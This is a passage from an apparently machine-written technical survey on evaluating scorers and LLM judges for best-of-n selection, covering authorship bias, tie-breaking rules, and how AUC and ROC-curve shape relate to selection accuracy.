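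Shared authorship, as well as indifference to style, may explain CBU's high HumanWin. The same mathematician wrote the human solution and the variants that CBU uses, and both could rely on the same key lemma. The human solution is therefore likely to contain the method that the variants need, while a correct model-written solution may take another route and help less. Testing CBU with variants by a different mathematician would show how much of its result depends on shared authorship.

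### Separating authorship from correctness

Every wrong solution in ExpertMath was written by a language model, so a scorer could rate the human solution above the wrong ones by recognizing human writing, without any mathematics. If it gave a 10 to human-written text and a 5 to everything else, its HumanWin would be 100%. Its MeanWin would also be 100%, because H alone would raise the mean of the correct solutions to 6, but its AUC would be 0.6.

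The opposite case is a scorer that ranks model-written solutions perfectly but underrates human-written ones. Suppose it gives the four correct model-written solutions an 8, the wrong ones a 5 and H a 4. HumanWin is 0, MeanWin is 1 and the AUC is 0.8. The GPT-OSS-120B judge shows a similar pattern, with a high MeanWin and a low HumanWin. Such a scorer would work perfectly for ordinary best-of-n, where all the candidates come from a language model. It would fail if human and model solutions were ranked together, or if someone used it to grade people's work.

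Wrong human-written solutions would separate the two influences. Let h₊ and h₋ be the mean scores of correct and wrong human-written solutions, and m₋ the mean score of wrong model-written ones. Then

h₊ − m₋ = (h₊ − h₋) + (h₋ − m₋).

HumanWin depends on the sign of the left side for each problem. The first bracket is the effect of correctness when the authors are human, and the second is the effect of authorship when the solution is wrong. Without any wrong human solutions, h₋ is unknown, and a positive result could come from either bracket. Wrong human solutions added to the test should contain mistakes that mathematicians really make, since crude errors would make the first bracket look too large.

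The other option is to rewrite each human solution in a model's style and have an expert confirm that the mathematics is unchanged. Any difference in score would then come from presentation. The rewrite would have to leave any gaps in the argument unfilled, or the score could change because the solution is more complete. A second rewrite with the gaps filled could be used to measure the effect of completeness separately.

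### Experiments with proofs and code

The closest published parallel to HumanWin has the same flaw. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, took problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and paired a correct solution from a website for contest mathematics with a wrong one by a language model. They then asked five models to judge each solution separately:

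| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong model-written solutions accepted | Right choice between the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| o1 | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 45% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 31% | 52% |

The last column comes from a second test, in which the judges were given both solutions and told that exactly one was correct. It is a pairwise version of HumanWin with a chance level of 50%. The three OpenAI models accepted wrong model-written solutions more often than correct ones from the website, which could reflect a preference for model-written text. But the models may instead have been unable to check the proofs, since none of the five solved more than 3.8% of the shortlist problems correctly. All five date from early 2025 or before, and current models are much stronger.

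In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge functions written by people and by the same eight models. They measured bias as the share of functions a judge accepts minus the share that pass the tests. For Java, every judge had a negative bias towards human-written functions, while the average bias towards each model's functions was positive. But the researchers had kept only problems whose human-written function passed the tests, so the pass rate for human code was 100% and the bias towards it could not be positive.

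A fairer comparison uses only functions that pass. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge in the study, rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions and 28% of all passing Java functions. The second group includes the human-written functions, so the rate for passing model-written ones must be below 28%. Authorship may not explain all the difference. The human-written functions cover every problem, while the passing model-written ones come mostly from problems that models can solve, which are probably also easier to judge. Comparing human and model functions for the same problem would remove this imbalance.

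The high rejection rates are out of date in any case. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs from public benchmarks. After correcting faulty labels, Farrag found that the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of buggy programs. Each buggy program is a variant of a correct one, so correctness changes while the style stays almost the same, which corresponds to the first bracket in the equation above. The study did not compare these programs with model-written ones, and the models may have seen these well-known benchmarks in training.

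### A shared taste for model-written text

Language models show the clearest preference for model-written text in a task where neither option is wrong. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had them choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices. All five models tested as judges favoured GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time. People chose them only 36% of the time, so the models' preference did not match that of human readers.

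Because the five judges had also written the descriptions, Żatuchin could check whether each one favoured its own text. Models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given the descriptions' appeal to all judges and each judge's general preference for model-written text (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). *QEDBENCH* (2026) found something similar for university-level proofs. After controlling for experts' grades, the judge's strictness and the proof's difficulty, it estimated that judging a proof from its own model family changed the judge's score by +0.033 for Gemini, −0.002 for Claude and −0.014 for DeepSeek. If most models share a general preference for model-written text, using a judge from a different developer than the generator will not remove it.

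Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that this sensitivity is associated with about 1% of the variance in the ranking of responses on average, and with 4% to 16% for individual language models. All the responses came from language models, so these numbers don't measure how reward models treat human writing. But they make it less likely that familiarity with one model's style could produce a HumanWin near zero.

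LLM judges and people also disagree about fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stories written by people and by language models, with the authorship hidden from all evaluators. Human readers found the two groups largely indistinguishable in quality. The LLM judge gave every model-written story a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality and overall creativity, so its scores on those dimensions would not help to choose the best one.

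Experiments that rewrite the text show less of an effect. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a language model rewrite human-written documents and found that an LLM judge did not grade the rewritten versions as more relevant to a search query. But relevance depends mostly on a document's subject, which rewriting hardly changes. Presentation is more likely to affect a judgement of mathematical rigour. Żatuchin cites another experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. This suggests that style explains a substantial part of that preference, but not all of it.

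*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of German law exams, has the design closest to what HumanWin needs. For each of 15 cases, the researchers selected one solution by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three human reviewers and an LLM judge graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing its origin. Most of the human authors were law students working under a two-hour limit, so their solutions were not necessarily good. The judge's grades correlated with the reviewers' at 0.76. On the human-written solutions, judges from two providers agreed with the reviewers well enough to pass a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer.

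These judges had a reference solution to compare with, unlike the ExpertMath judges. A correlation within one group of solutions also cannot show a constant bonus for model-written work. Subtracting the reviewers' average grade from the judge's, separately for human-written and model-written solutions, would measure that bonus directly.

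## How should tied scores be counted?

Scorer C gives a 10 to seven of the ten candidates, four correct and three wrong, so the scores alone do not determine whether best-of-n returns a correct solution. An evaluation needs a rule for counting ties, and the choice of rule can change a published result more than a better scorer would.

### Where ties come from

The simplest cause of ties is a scale with few values. If a scorer uses K values, two candidates drawn at random from a large collection share a score with probability at least 1/K, and exactly 1/K only if all K values are equally common. A pass-or-fail test therefore gives at least half of such pairs the same score.

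Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models grade the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several formats. The ranges cover the three judges:

| Format | Chance that two random responses tie | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% |

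The longest scale has twenty times as many values as the five-point scale but only about two to three times its resolution. The judges used 33 to 37 of the 101 possible grades. Depending on the judge, 74.7% to 99.6% of the grades were multiples of five. The judges graded each response only once, and averaging repeated grades would break many ties.

Judges' grades also cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that preferred responses often got more than 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly less. In Landesberg's study, 66.5% of pairs tied, and at least two responses shared the highest grade on 99% of prompts.

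Some ties are harmless because the candidates are identical. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) separates these from ties between different outputs. On two datasets of tables, the judge gave both outputs the same score in 49.1% and 37.5% of the pairs whose outputs differed. Among pairs that clearly differed in quality, the tie rates were 42.2% and 23.6%.

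Rounding in computer arithmetic can also create ties, even when a strictly increasing function would preserve the order of the scores in exact arithmetic. For example, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, it maps both 18 and 25 to exactly 1, so two clearly different scores become tied.

### Expected values under random tie-breaking

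Half credit in pairwise AUC is the average result of breaking ties at random. If every order of the tied candidates is equally likely, a correct candidate comes before a wrong one it is tied with in exactly half of the orders, because swapping the two reverses which comes first. The pair therefore contributes ½ on average. The expected total is the sum of the averages for all pairs, even though the outcomes of different pairs depend on one another, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUC formula with half credit.

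The same reasoning applies to top-1 accuracy. If m candidates tie for the highest score and c of them are correct, each tied candidate is equally likely to come first, so the expected Acc@1 is c/m.

For Recall@k, only a tied block that crosses the cutoff matters. Let a be the number of candidates above the block, and let a₊ be the number of those that are correct. The block has m candidates, c of them correct, and k − a of its m places lie inside the cutoff. Each candidate in the block lands in one of those places with probability (k − a)/m, and so

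expected Recall@k = (a₊ + c · (k − a)/m) / |C|.

Dividing the same count by k instead of |C| gives the expected precision@k. Hit@k needs a different formula because a second correct candidate in the top k doesn't raise the score. If no correct candidate ranks above the block, the expected value is 1 − C(m − c, k − a)/C(m, k − a), which has the same form as the pass@k estimator.

For scorer C, the tied block at the top has m = 7 and c = 4. The expected Acc@1 is 4/7, or 0.57. The expected Recall@5 is (4 · 5/7)/5, which is also 4/7. The two are equal only because the pool has five correct candidates and the shortlist has five places. The AUC with half credit is 0.64, as before.

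Two other rules give the range of possible results. The optimistic rule puts the correct candidates first within every tied block, and the pessimistic rule puts the wrong ones first.

| Metric for scorer C | Pessimistic | Expected | Optimistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acc@1 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Recall@5 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise AUC | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| HumanWin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MeanWin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

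The AUC bounds differ by the share of correct-wrong pairs that tie, here 12/25. HumanWin and MeanWin do not change because they compare values without sorting the candidates. They need half credit only when the two compared values are equal.

An evaluation could also break each tie once at random, but this adds noise. On 70 problems that all had scorer C's pattern at the top, it would give Acc@1 a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Using the expected value avoids this noise and takes no more work to compute.

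Ties also change the formula for the accuracy of best-of-n in smaller draws from a pool of N. Instead of going through the ranking one candidate at a time, the sum goes through the tied blocks:

Σ (c/m) · [C(N − a, n) − C(N − a − m, n)] / C(N, n).

For each block, a, m and c have the same meanings as before, and an untied candidate counts as a block of one. The bracket counts the draws whose highest score belongs to that block. For scorer C, the expected accuracy is 0.50 with one candidate, 0.58 with two, and 0.57 with any number from four to ten. More samples don't help because almost every draw ends in a random pick from the same seven candidates.

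### The missing rule in ExpertMath

Son and colleagues give half credit for ties in AUC, HumanWin and MeanWin, but their definitions of Acc@1 and Recall@5 have no rule for tied candidates.

The omission could matter for the two Qwen judges, whose grades concentrate near 10. Averaging makes ties less likely, since the mean of 64 whole-number grades from 1 to 10 can take 577 values, but candidates that receive a 10 in every run still tie.

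CBU can produce ties too. If the variants are so hard that the model never solves them, every candidate scores 0. The AUC of that pool is 0.5, as it should be for a scorer without information, but its Acc@1 depends on how the evaluation program orders the candidates. The definitions allow a program that lists correct solutions first and leaves tied candidates in place to count the pool as a success.

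### A ranking of methods that reversed

Researchers had already found this kind of error in evaluations of programs that predict missing facts in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Such a program ranks the entities that could complete a fact. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) compared placing the correct entity at the top, at the bottom or at random among those with the same score, and recommended random placement. *MLMLM* (2020) points out that a program that gives every entity the same score gets a perfect result if the correct one is always placed at the top.

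The clearest measurements come from systems that recommend items to groups of people, such as a film for a group of friends. Ma and Cheng (2026) re-evaluated five recent methods in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* In the usual test, a method ranks one item that the group chose among 100 random others. HR@K, the hit ratio, is the share of tests in which the chosen item reaches the top K. The published programs listed the chosen item first and then sorted by score, which tended to leave it ahead of the items it tied with.

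Ma and Cheng scored the same predictions twice, placing the chosen item first among its ties in one case and last in the other. On the film dataset CAMRa2011, the AlignGroup method's HR@1 was 0.789 with first place and 0.003 with last place. DHMAE's fell from 0.972 to 0.

Their tie-aware formula is the expected Recall@K for a single correct item. If a items score higher than the chosen one and b items share its score, including the chosen item itself, its rank is equally likely to be any number from a + 1 to a + b. The expected result is the share of those ranks inside the cutoff:

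HR@K = max(0, min(K, a + b) − a) / b.

An item that ties with seven others at the top adds 1/8 to HR@1 instead of 1. The table shows how this changes the results of the four methods that used the same test. DHMAE ranked the chosen item against the whole catalogue, so its results are not comparable.

| Method | HR@1, original program | HR@1, tie-aware | Average number of items sharing the top score | Tie-aware HR@1 without the extra sigmoid |
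|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DGGVAE | 0.932 | 0.061 | 18.2 | 0.227 |
| AlignGroup | 0.740 | 0.109 | 8.6 | 0.215 |
| ITR | 0.606 | 0.142 | 5.3 | 0.213 |
| ConsRec | 0.223 | 0.221 | 1.0 | 0.221 |

The tie-aware formula exactly reverses the order of the methods. DGGVAE, which had appeared to be the best, had the most ties, and ConsRec, which had appeared to be the worst, had almost none. Most of the ties came from an extra sigmoid that the affected programs applied to every score. When Ma and Cheng retrained the methods without it, all four scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other. CubeRec, an older method, reached 0.225, so most of the reported progress on this measure disappeared.

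The tie rule matters less with a longer shortlist. AlignGroup's HR@10 fell only from 0.832 to 0.778, because a block of eight or nine tied items usually fits into the top ten. A bad tie rule is therefore most likely to distort top-1 accuracy.

Fixed tie-breaking rules also affect best-of-n with an LLM judge, even when they don't systematically favour the correct candidate. In the table-recognition study, a judge selected from eight candidates in each of 40 cases. Compared with a random pick, the average quality score of its choices was 0.0027 higher when the earliest tied candidate won, 0.0003 lower when the latest won, and 0.0045 higher when ties were broken at random. Random tie-breaking can score higher than both fixed rules because they are only two of the possible ways to break the ties, and others can score higher. None of the three results differed significantly from a random pick,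 so reporting only one would have suggested more precision than the data allow.

### Testing the evaluation program

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, use a simple test for this error. They shuffle the candidates in each pool, keeping each candidate's label and score with it. If the program's ranking changes, the input order affects the result. A program that reports expected values should return the same values after the shuffle.

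They applied this idea to 30,000 tests with Amazon beauty products. Each test listed one product the user had reviewed, followed by 30 random ones. The score counted attributes, such as "fragrance-free", that a product shared with the user's earlier purchases, and ties occurred in every test. When tied products kept their input order, the reviewed product reached the top ten in 99.97% of tests. When ties were broken by a rule unrelated to input order, it did so in 35.3%. A random ranking would achieve 10/31, or 32.3%, so the score held almost no information and its near-perfect result came from the input order. For a different score, with ties in only 0.39% of tests, the two rules gave almost the same results.

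A hash replaced the input order as the rule for breaking ties. It is a fixed calculation that turns the user's and product's identification numbers into an arbitrary-looking number. Sorting tied candidates by this number gives the same ranking every time, regardless of input order, which is useful for a system that must return one candidate. For an evaluation, the exact expected value is better because it does not depend on a particular hash, although the average over 100 different hashes was almost identical to it. Shuffling the whole pool before sorting also removes the bias, but moving only the correct candidate to a random position generally does not, because its position among the candidates it ties with may still not be random.

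Guo and colleagues recommend that an evaluation with many ties report six things:

- how the researchers assembled the candidate set;
- the order of the candidates before sorting, and whether the correct one has a fixed position;
- how often scores tie, how often a correct candidate is involved, and how often a tied block crosses the cutoff;
- the rule for breaking ties;
- the result of the shuffling test;
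- the metric under a second tie rule, or its exact expected value.

If the real system breaks ties with a rule more informative than random choice, the evaluation should use that rule instead of random tie-breaking, since the initial score and the tie-breaking rule together form the scorer. Galanti and colleagues, for example, used log-probability to choose among programs that passed the same tests.

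### The case against half credit

Half credit gives the same AUC of 0.5 to a scorer that ties every pair and to one that assigns random scores. More generally, if a share t of the correct-wrong pairs tie and the scorer orders a share p of the others correctly,

AUC = t/2 + (1 − t) · p.

A scorer that ties 80% of pairs and is always right about the rest has an AUC of 0.6. So does one that never ties and is right 60% of the time. The first is more useful in combination with another scorer, which can break its ties. If a third scorer has an AUC of 0.7 on the tied pairs, using it to break the ties raises the first scorer's AUC to 0.76.

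Real judges can resemble the first case. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested language models on pairs of text passages, one more relevant to a search query than the other. The models tied about 24% to 45% of the pairs, but chose the more relevant passage in more than 85% of the rest.

Changing the prompt can turn a judge's correct decisions into ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion, one with complete reasoning and one with a step missing or weakened. The weaker answer also displayed citations. They then told the judges, with increasing strictness, to ignore such formatting. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer every time. With the strictest prompt, it chose the better answer in 2% of cases and called nearly all the others ties. Counting each tie as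 half a win would give a score of about 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the judge almost never preferred the worse answer. When a first step removed the citations but kept the reasoning, the commercial models chose correctly in at least 97% of cases.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tie. A tie is correct if the two answers differ only in presentation, reasonable if people also disagree about which is better, and a failure if people clearly see a difference. Pairwise AUC compares only correct solutions with wrong ones, so every tie in the calculation is a failure. Ties between two correct solutions are not counted.

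If tied pairs were left out, a scorer could get a perfect result by deciding only the easiest pairs. Gondara and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that reduces its denominator when scores tie. For the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tau-b was higher for accept-or-reject verdicts (0.55) than for grades from 0 to 100 (0.52). Yet selecting by verdict gave a top response, according to GPT-4's reference grades, on only 50.5% of prompts, compared with 60.7% when selecting by grade and 35.7% when picking at random.

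AUC with half credit does not have this fault because it keeps tied pairs in the denominator: 2 · AUC − 1 = (wins − losses) / (|C| · |W|). It should still be reported with the tie rate and the accuracy on untied pairs, which are 48% and 10/13 (77%) for scorer C. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes a similar split for metrics that grade translations. One of its measures is the share of correctly ordered pairs among those the metric does not tie, and another is the share among all pairs that people do not consider tied. For correct-wrong pairs, the first is the accuracy on untied pairs and the second is the pessimistic AUC, which is 0.40 for scorer C.

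### Several equally good answers

Tied scores are different from tied quality. The five correct solutions in an ExpertMath pool have the same label, whether or not a scorer gives them the same score. The ranking metrics do not penalise a scorer for scoring one correct solution above another.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also count a tie as half a win, but their pairwise error compares the scorer's ordering with the true quality ordering over all pairs, including those with the same label. A reversed pair adds 1 to the error, and a pair that ties in only one of the two orderings adds ½. Suppose a scorer ranks all five correct solutions in the artificial pool above the wrong ones and gives ten different scores. Its AUC is 1. But 20 of the 45 pairs have the same label, and if quality means only correctness, each of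 them adds ½, so the average error is 10/45, or 0.22.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) test both kinds of tie in *RewardBench 2*. In five of the benchmark's six parts, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones. They found that language models grading from 1 to 10 often gave several responses the same grade. If the good response shares the top grade with one, two or three others, the judge earns 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 of a point. This is the expected Acc@1 with one correct candidate, so a judge that gives all four responses the same grade gets 25%, the chance level.

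The sixth part, Ties, has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. Scores of 9 for red, 8 for green and 3 for brown meet both conditions. If green gets a 4 instead, the order is still right, but the gap between red and green is 5, while the gap between green and brown is only 1.

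Handling ties is a separate skill from picking the one good response. The reward model with the best overall score, 84.1, scored 81.2 on the Ties part, while the third-place model scored 90.6. In best-of-n, an arbitrary preference among correct answers is harmless because returning any of them is a success. In reinforcement learning, such a preference could train a model to give the same correct answer every time.

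## Does a higher AUC mean better best-of-n selection?

With two candidates, it does. Take two independent solutions to a problem with base accuracy π. With probability π² both are correct and any choice succeeds, and with probability (1 − π)² both are wrong and any choice fails. In the remaining cases, which have probability 2π(1 − π), the scorer has to pick the correct one of a correct-wrong pair, and pairwise AUC is the success rate on such pairs. Therefore

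accuracy of best-of-2 = π² + 2π(1 − π) · AUC.

Subtracting π leaves the gain over a single sample:

gain = 2π(1 − π) · (AUC − ½).

If the base accuracy π is 0.3 and the AUC is 0.8, best-of-2 has an accuracy of 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.426. A perfect scorer would reach 0.51, so this one achieves 60% of the possible gain over π. This fraction, the normalised gain, is always 2 · AUC − 1 at n = 2, whatever the base accuracy.

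The identity holds for one problem at a time. Across problems, each AUC's contribution to the average gain is weighted by π(1 − π), so an equally weighted mean AUC can mislead even at n = 2. Suppose one problem has π = 0.5 and another has π = 0.05. A scorer with an AUC of 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second gains 10 percentage points on average. Swapping the two AUCs leaves their mean at 0.7 but reduces the average gain to 1.9 points. For pools of equal size, weighting each problem's AUC by its number of correct-wrong pairs fixes this.

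### Two scorers with the same AUC

AUC no longer determines best-of-n accuracy once n reaches 3. For example, suppose two pass-or-fail scorers judge solutions to a problem with π = 0.3. The strict scorer accepts half of the correct solutions and no wrong ones. The lenient scorer accepts all correct solutions and half of the wrong ones. Each orders half of the correct-wrong pairs correctly and ties the other half, so both have an AUC of 0.75 and a best-of-2 accuracy of 0.405.

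| Candidates (n) | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer | Ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Every solution the strict scorer accepts is correct, so selection succeeds whenever it accepts at least one sample. It accepts each sample with probability 0.15, and the resulting accuracy is 1 − 0.7 · 0.85ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 1 as n grows. The lenient scorer accepts 30 correct and 35 wrong solutions out of every hundred samples, so its accuracy levels off at 30/65, or about 0.46, much as the earlier accept-or-reject scorer's did.

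A scorer with a lower AUC can even be better at selection. If the strict scorer accepted only 30% of correct solutions, its AUC would fall to 0.65 and its best-of-2 accuracy to 0.36. At n = 10, it would still select a correct solution 70% of the time, far more often than the lenient scorer.

LLM judges that give many top grades resemble the lenient scorer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives an example in which the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90. If the judge ties all four at the top, the expected quality of the selected response is about 0.74.

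### The shape of the ROC curve

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given problem the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on the base accuracy and the scorer's ROC curve. Let T(F) be the true positive rate at a false positive rate of F. The accuracy is

1 − (1 − π) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

The subtracted term is the probability of failure, meaning that a wrong solution has the highest score. Any of the n samples could be that solution, and each is wrong with probability 1 − π. F is the share of wrong solutions that would outscore this sample, and T(F) is the share of correct ones. Each other sample scores lower with probability ψ(F), and all n − 1 of them must score lower for this sample to rank first. The integral averages over F from 0 to 1 because a random wrong solution is equally likely to fall anywhere in the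 ranking of wrong solutions.

At n = 2, the exponent is 1 and the integral depends only on the area under the ROC curve, which recovers the identity above. With more candidates, the higher exponent gives more weight to points where ψ is close to 1. These points are at the left end of the curve, where F and T(F) are small, so the highest scores matter most.

If one scorer's ROC curve is never below another's, that scorer's best-of-n accuracy is at least as high for every n, because a higher T(F) lowers ψ. AUC and best-of-n accuracy can therefore rank two scorers differently only if their curves cross. The strict and lenient scorers' curves cross at F = 1/3, and the strict scorer's curve is higher when F is below 1/3.

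For very large n, only the start of the curve matters. If it begins above zero, as the strict scorer's does, some correct solutions outscore every wrong one and the accuracy approaches 1. If it begins at zero with slope s, Dorner and colleagues show that the limit is

sπ / (sπ + 1 − π).

Selection can multiply the generator's odds of being correct by at most the slope s. The lenient scorer has a slope of 2, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 6 to 7, an accuracy of 0.46. Scorer C in the artificial pool gives its top grade to 4/5 of the correct solutions and 3/5 of the wrong ones, so its slope is 4/3. That turns even odds into 4 to 3, which is why its accuracy stayed near 0.57.

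The slope needed for reliable selection rises quickly as problems get harder. To reach 90% accuracy in the limit, a scorer needs a slope of 21 when π is 0.3 and 891 when π is 0.01. A slope of 891 means that a correct solution is 891 times as likely to receive a top score as a wrong one.

### When more samples do harm

Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The slope at any point is the rate at which correct solutions receive the corresponding score, divided by the rate for wrong solutions. On a concave curve, a higher score is therefore never weaker evidence of correctness than a lower one.

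Scorer A's curve is not concave. It starts flat because W1, a wrong solution, has the highest score, and then it rises steeply. W1's rank also made best-of-n worse in large draws from the pool. With labelled solutions, one could fix this by treating the top six scores as a tie. The first part of the curve would become a straight line with slope 5, the AUC would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and best-of-10 would succeed 5/6 of the time instead of never. On new problems, merging the top scores would help only if wrong solutions were again ranked first.

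Such a scorer can also be used for rejection sampling, which draws solutions one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. With the strict scorer and π = 0.3, rejection sampling needs 6.7 samples on average and always returns a correct solution, whereas best-of-7 is right 74% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with a concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows. But rejection sampling uses a varying number of samples and is difficult to run in parallel.

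### Small pools do not predict large ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at large n can't, in general, be extrapolated from accuracy at small n. For any scorer whose limiting accuracy is below 1, any n and any margin of error, there are two other scorers that match its accuracy within that margin up to that n. As more solutions are sampled, one of the two approaches perfect accuracy and the other approaches zero.

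The reason is that very rare scores have almost no effect on small pools. Suppose one sample in 10,000 is a wrong solution with an unbeatable score. Best-of-10 encounters such a solution about once in 1,000 attempts, but best-of-100,000 almost always does, and so selects a wrong answer. If the rare unbeatable solutions are correct instead, accuracy approaches 1. A concave curve can't decline, but concavity doesn't usefully limit how much accuracy can improve later.

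This result matters when researchers test a scorer on small pools and then use it on much larger ones. It matters less to someone who will never draw more than 16 candidates, because they can score pools of at least that size and estimate accuracy at n = 16 directly.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with open-weight Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and scorers. The scorers reasoned about each solution and graded it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the researchers averaged the grades. They sampled and scored 1,000 solutions to each of a few GSM8K questions. On one question, the accuracy of best-of-n was nearly identical for different scorers up to n = 3 and then diverged. The formula predicted the accuracies closely, but the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 solutions they used to simulate selection. The match therefore confirms the calculation but is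 little evidence of how well the formula would predict accuracy on new samples.

They then ran both selection methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B as the scorer. On GSM8K, the two scorers did equally well with few samples but differed noticeably with more. On both datasets, rejection sampling beat best-of-n with few samples, but the difference disappeared as the number of samples grew. The theory covers single problems, so these results are evidence that the same patterns can hold on average over a dataset.

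### A contest between the highest scores

Yano and colleagues study the same question using the distributions of scores. A large pool of n solutions contains about nπ correct ones and n(1 − π) wrong ones, and best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct solution outscores every wrong one. As n grows, the highest score in each group moves further into the upper tail of that group's distribution, so the top score overall eventually comes from the group with the heavier upper tail.

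Accuracy at the start depends on AUC, because best-of-2 beats a single sample exactly when AUC is above ½. Combining the start with the eventual winner gives four patterns:

| AUC | Eventual winner | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | Correct | Improves towards 1 |
| Below ½ | Correct | Falls at first, then recovers towards 1 |
| Above ½ | Wrong | Improves at first, then falls towards 0 |
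| Below ½ | Wrong | Falls towards 0 |

In the artificial pool, scorer B is a small version of the second pattern and scorer A of the third.

The conditions are simple if both sets of scores follow Gaussian distributions. Let the correct solutions' scores have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and the wrong ones' μw and σw. Then

AUC = Φ((μc − μw) / √(σc² + σw²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Accuracy improves at first if μc is larger than μw, but the larger standard deviation wins in the end. The means decide the outcome only if the standard deviations are equal.

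Yano and colleagues call the third pattern reward hacking. In the Gaussian case it occurs when correct solutions have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread. The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Around this pool size, the highest score among wrong solutions becomes about as high as the highest score among correct ones. The size is an approximation for large n that leaves out π, and accuracy can peak at a different size.

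Suppose a first scorer has a mean gap of 1, with σc = 1 and σw = 1.5. Its AUC is 0.71 and n* is about 7. A second scorer has a gap of only 0.5, but both standard deviations are 1, and its AUC is 0.64. For π = 0.3, numerical integration gives these accuracies:

| Candidates (n) | First scorer, AUC 0.71 | Second scorer, AUC 0.64 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
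| 10 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The scorer with the higher AUC is more accurate up to n = 5 and less accurate from n = 10 on. By n = 100 it is less accurate than a single sample, and at n = 1,000 its accuracy is about 10%, compared with about 68% for the other scorer. Its ROC curve has a slope of zero at the origin because its extremely high scores almost always belong to wrong solutions, while the other scorer's curve has an infinite slope there.

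Best-of-n selection can need many candidates before it succeeds reliably. With a perfect scorer, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as n grows. Yano and colleagues find that with Gaussian scores it shrinks more slowly, roughly as a power of n, when correct solutions have the larger spread. It shrinks more slowly still when the spreads are equal, which is why the second scorer fails about a third of the time even with 1,000 candidates.

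### Scores from real reward models

Yano and colleagues first checked the four patterns on artificial Gaussian scores, where the curves behaved as predicted and n* was close to the best pool size. They then scored the solutions from *Large Language Monkeys* with six reward models. That dataset has 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming.

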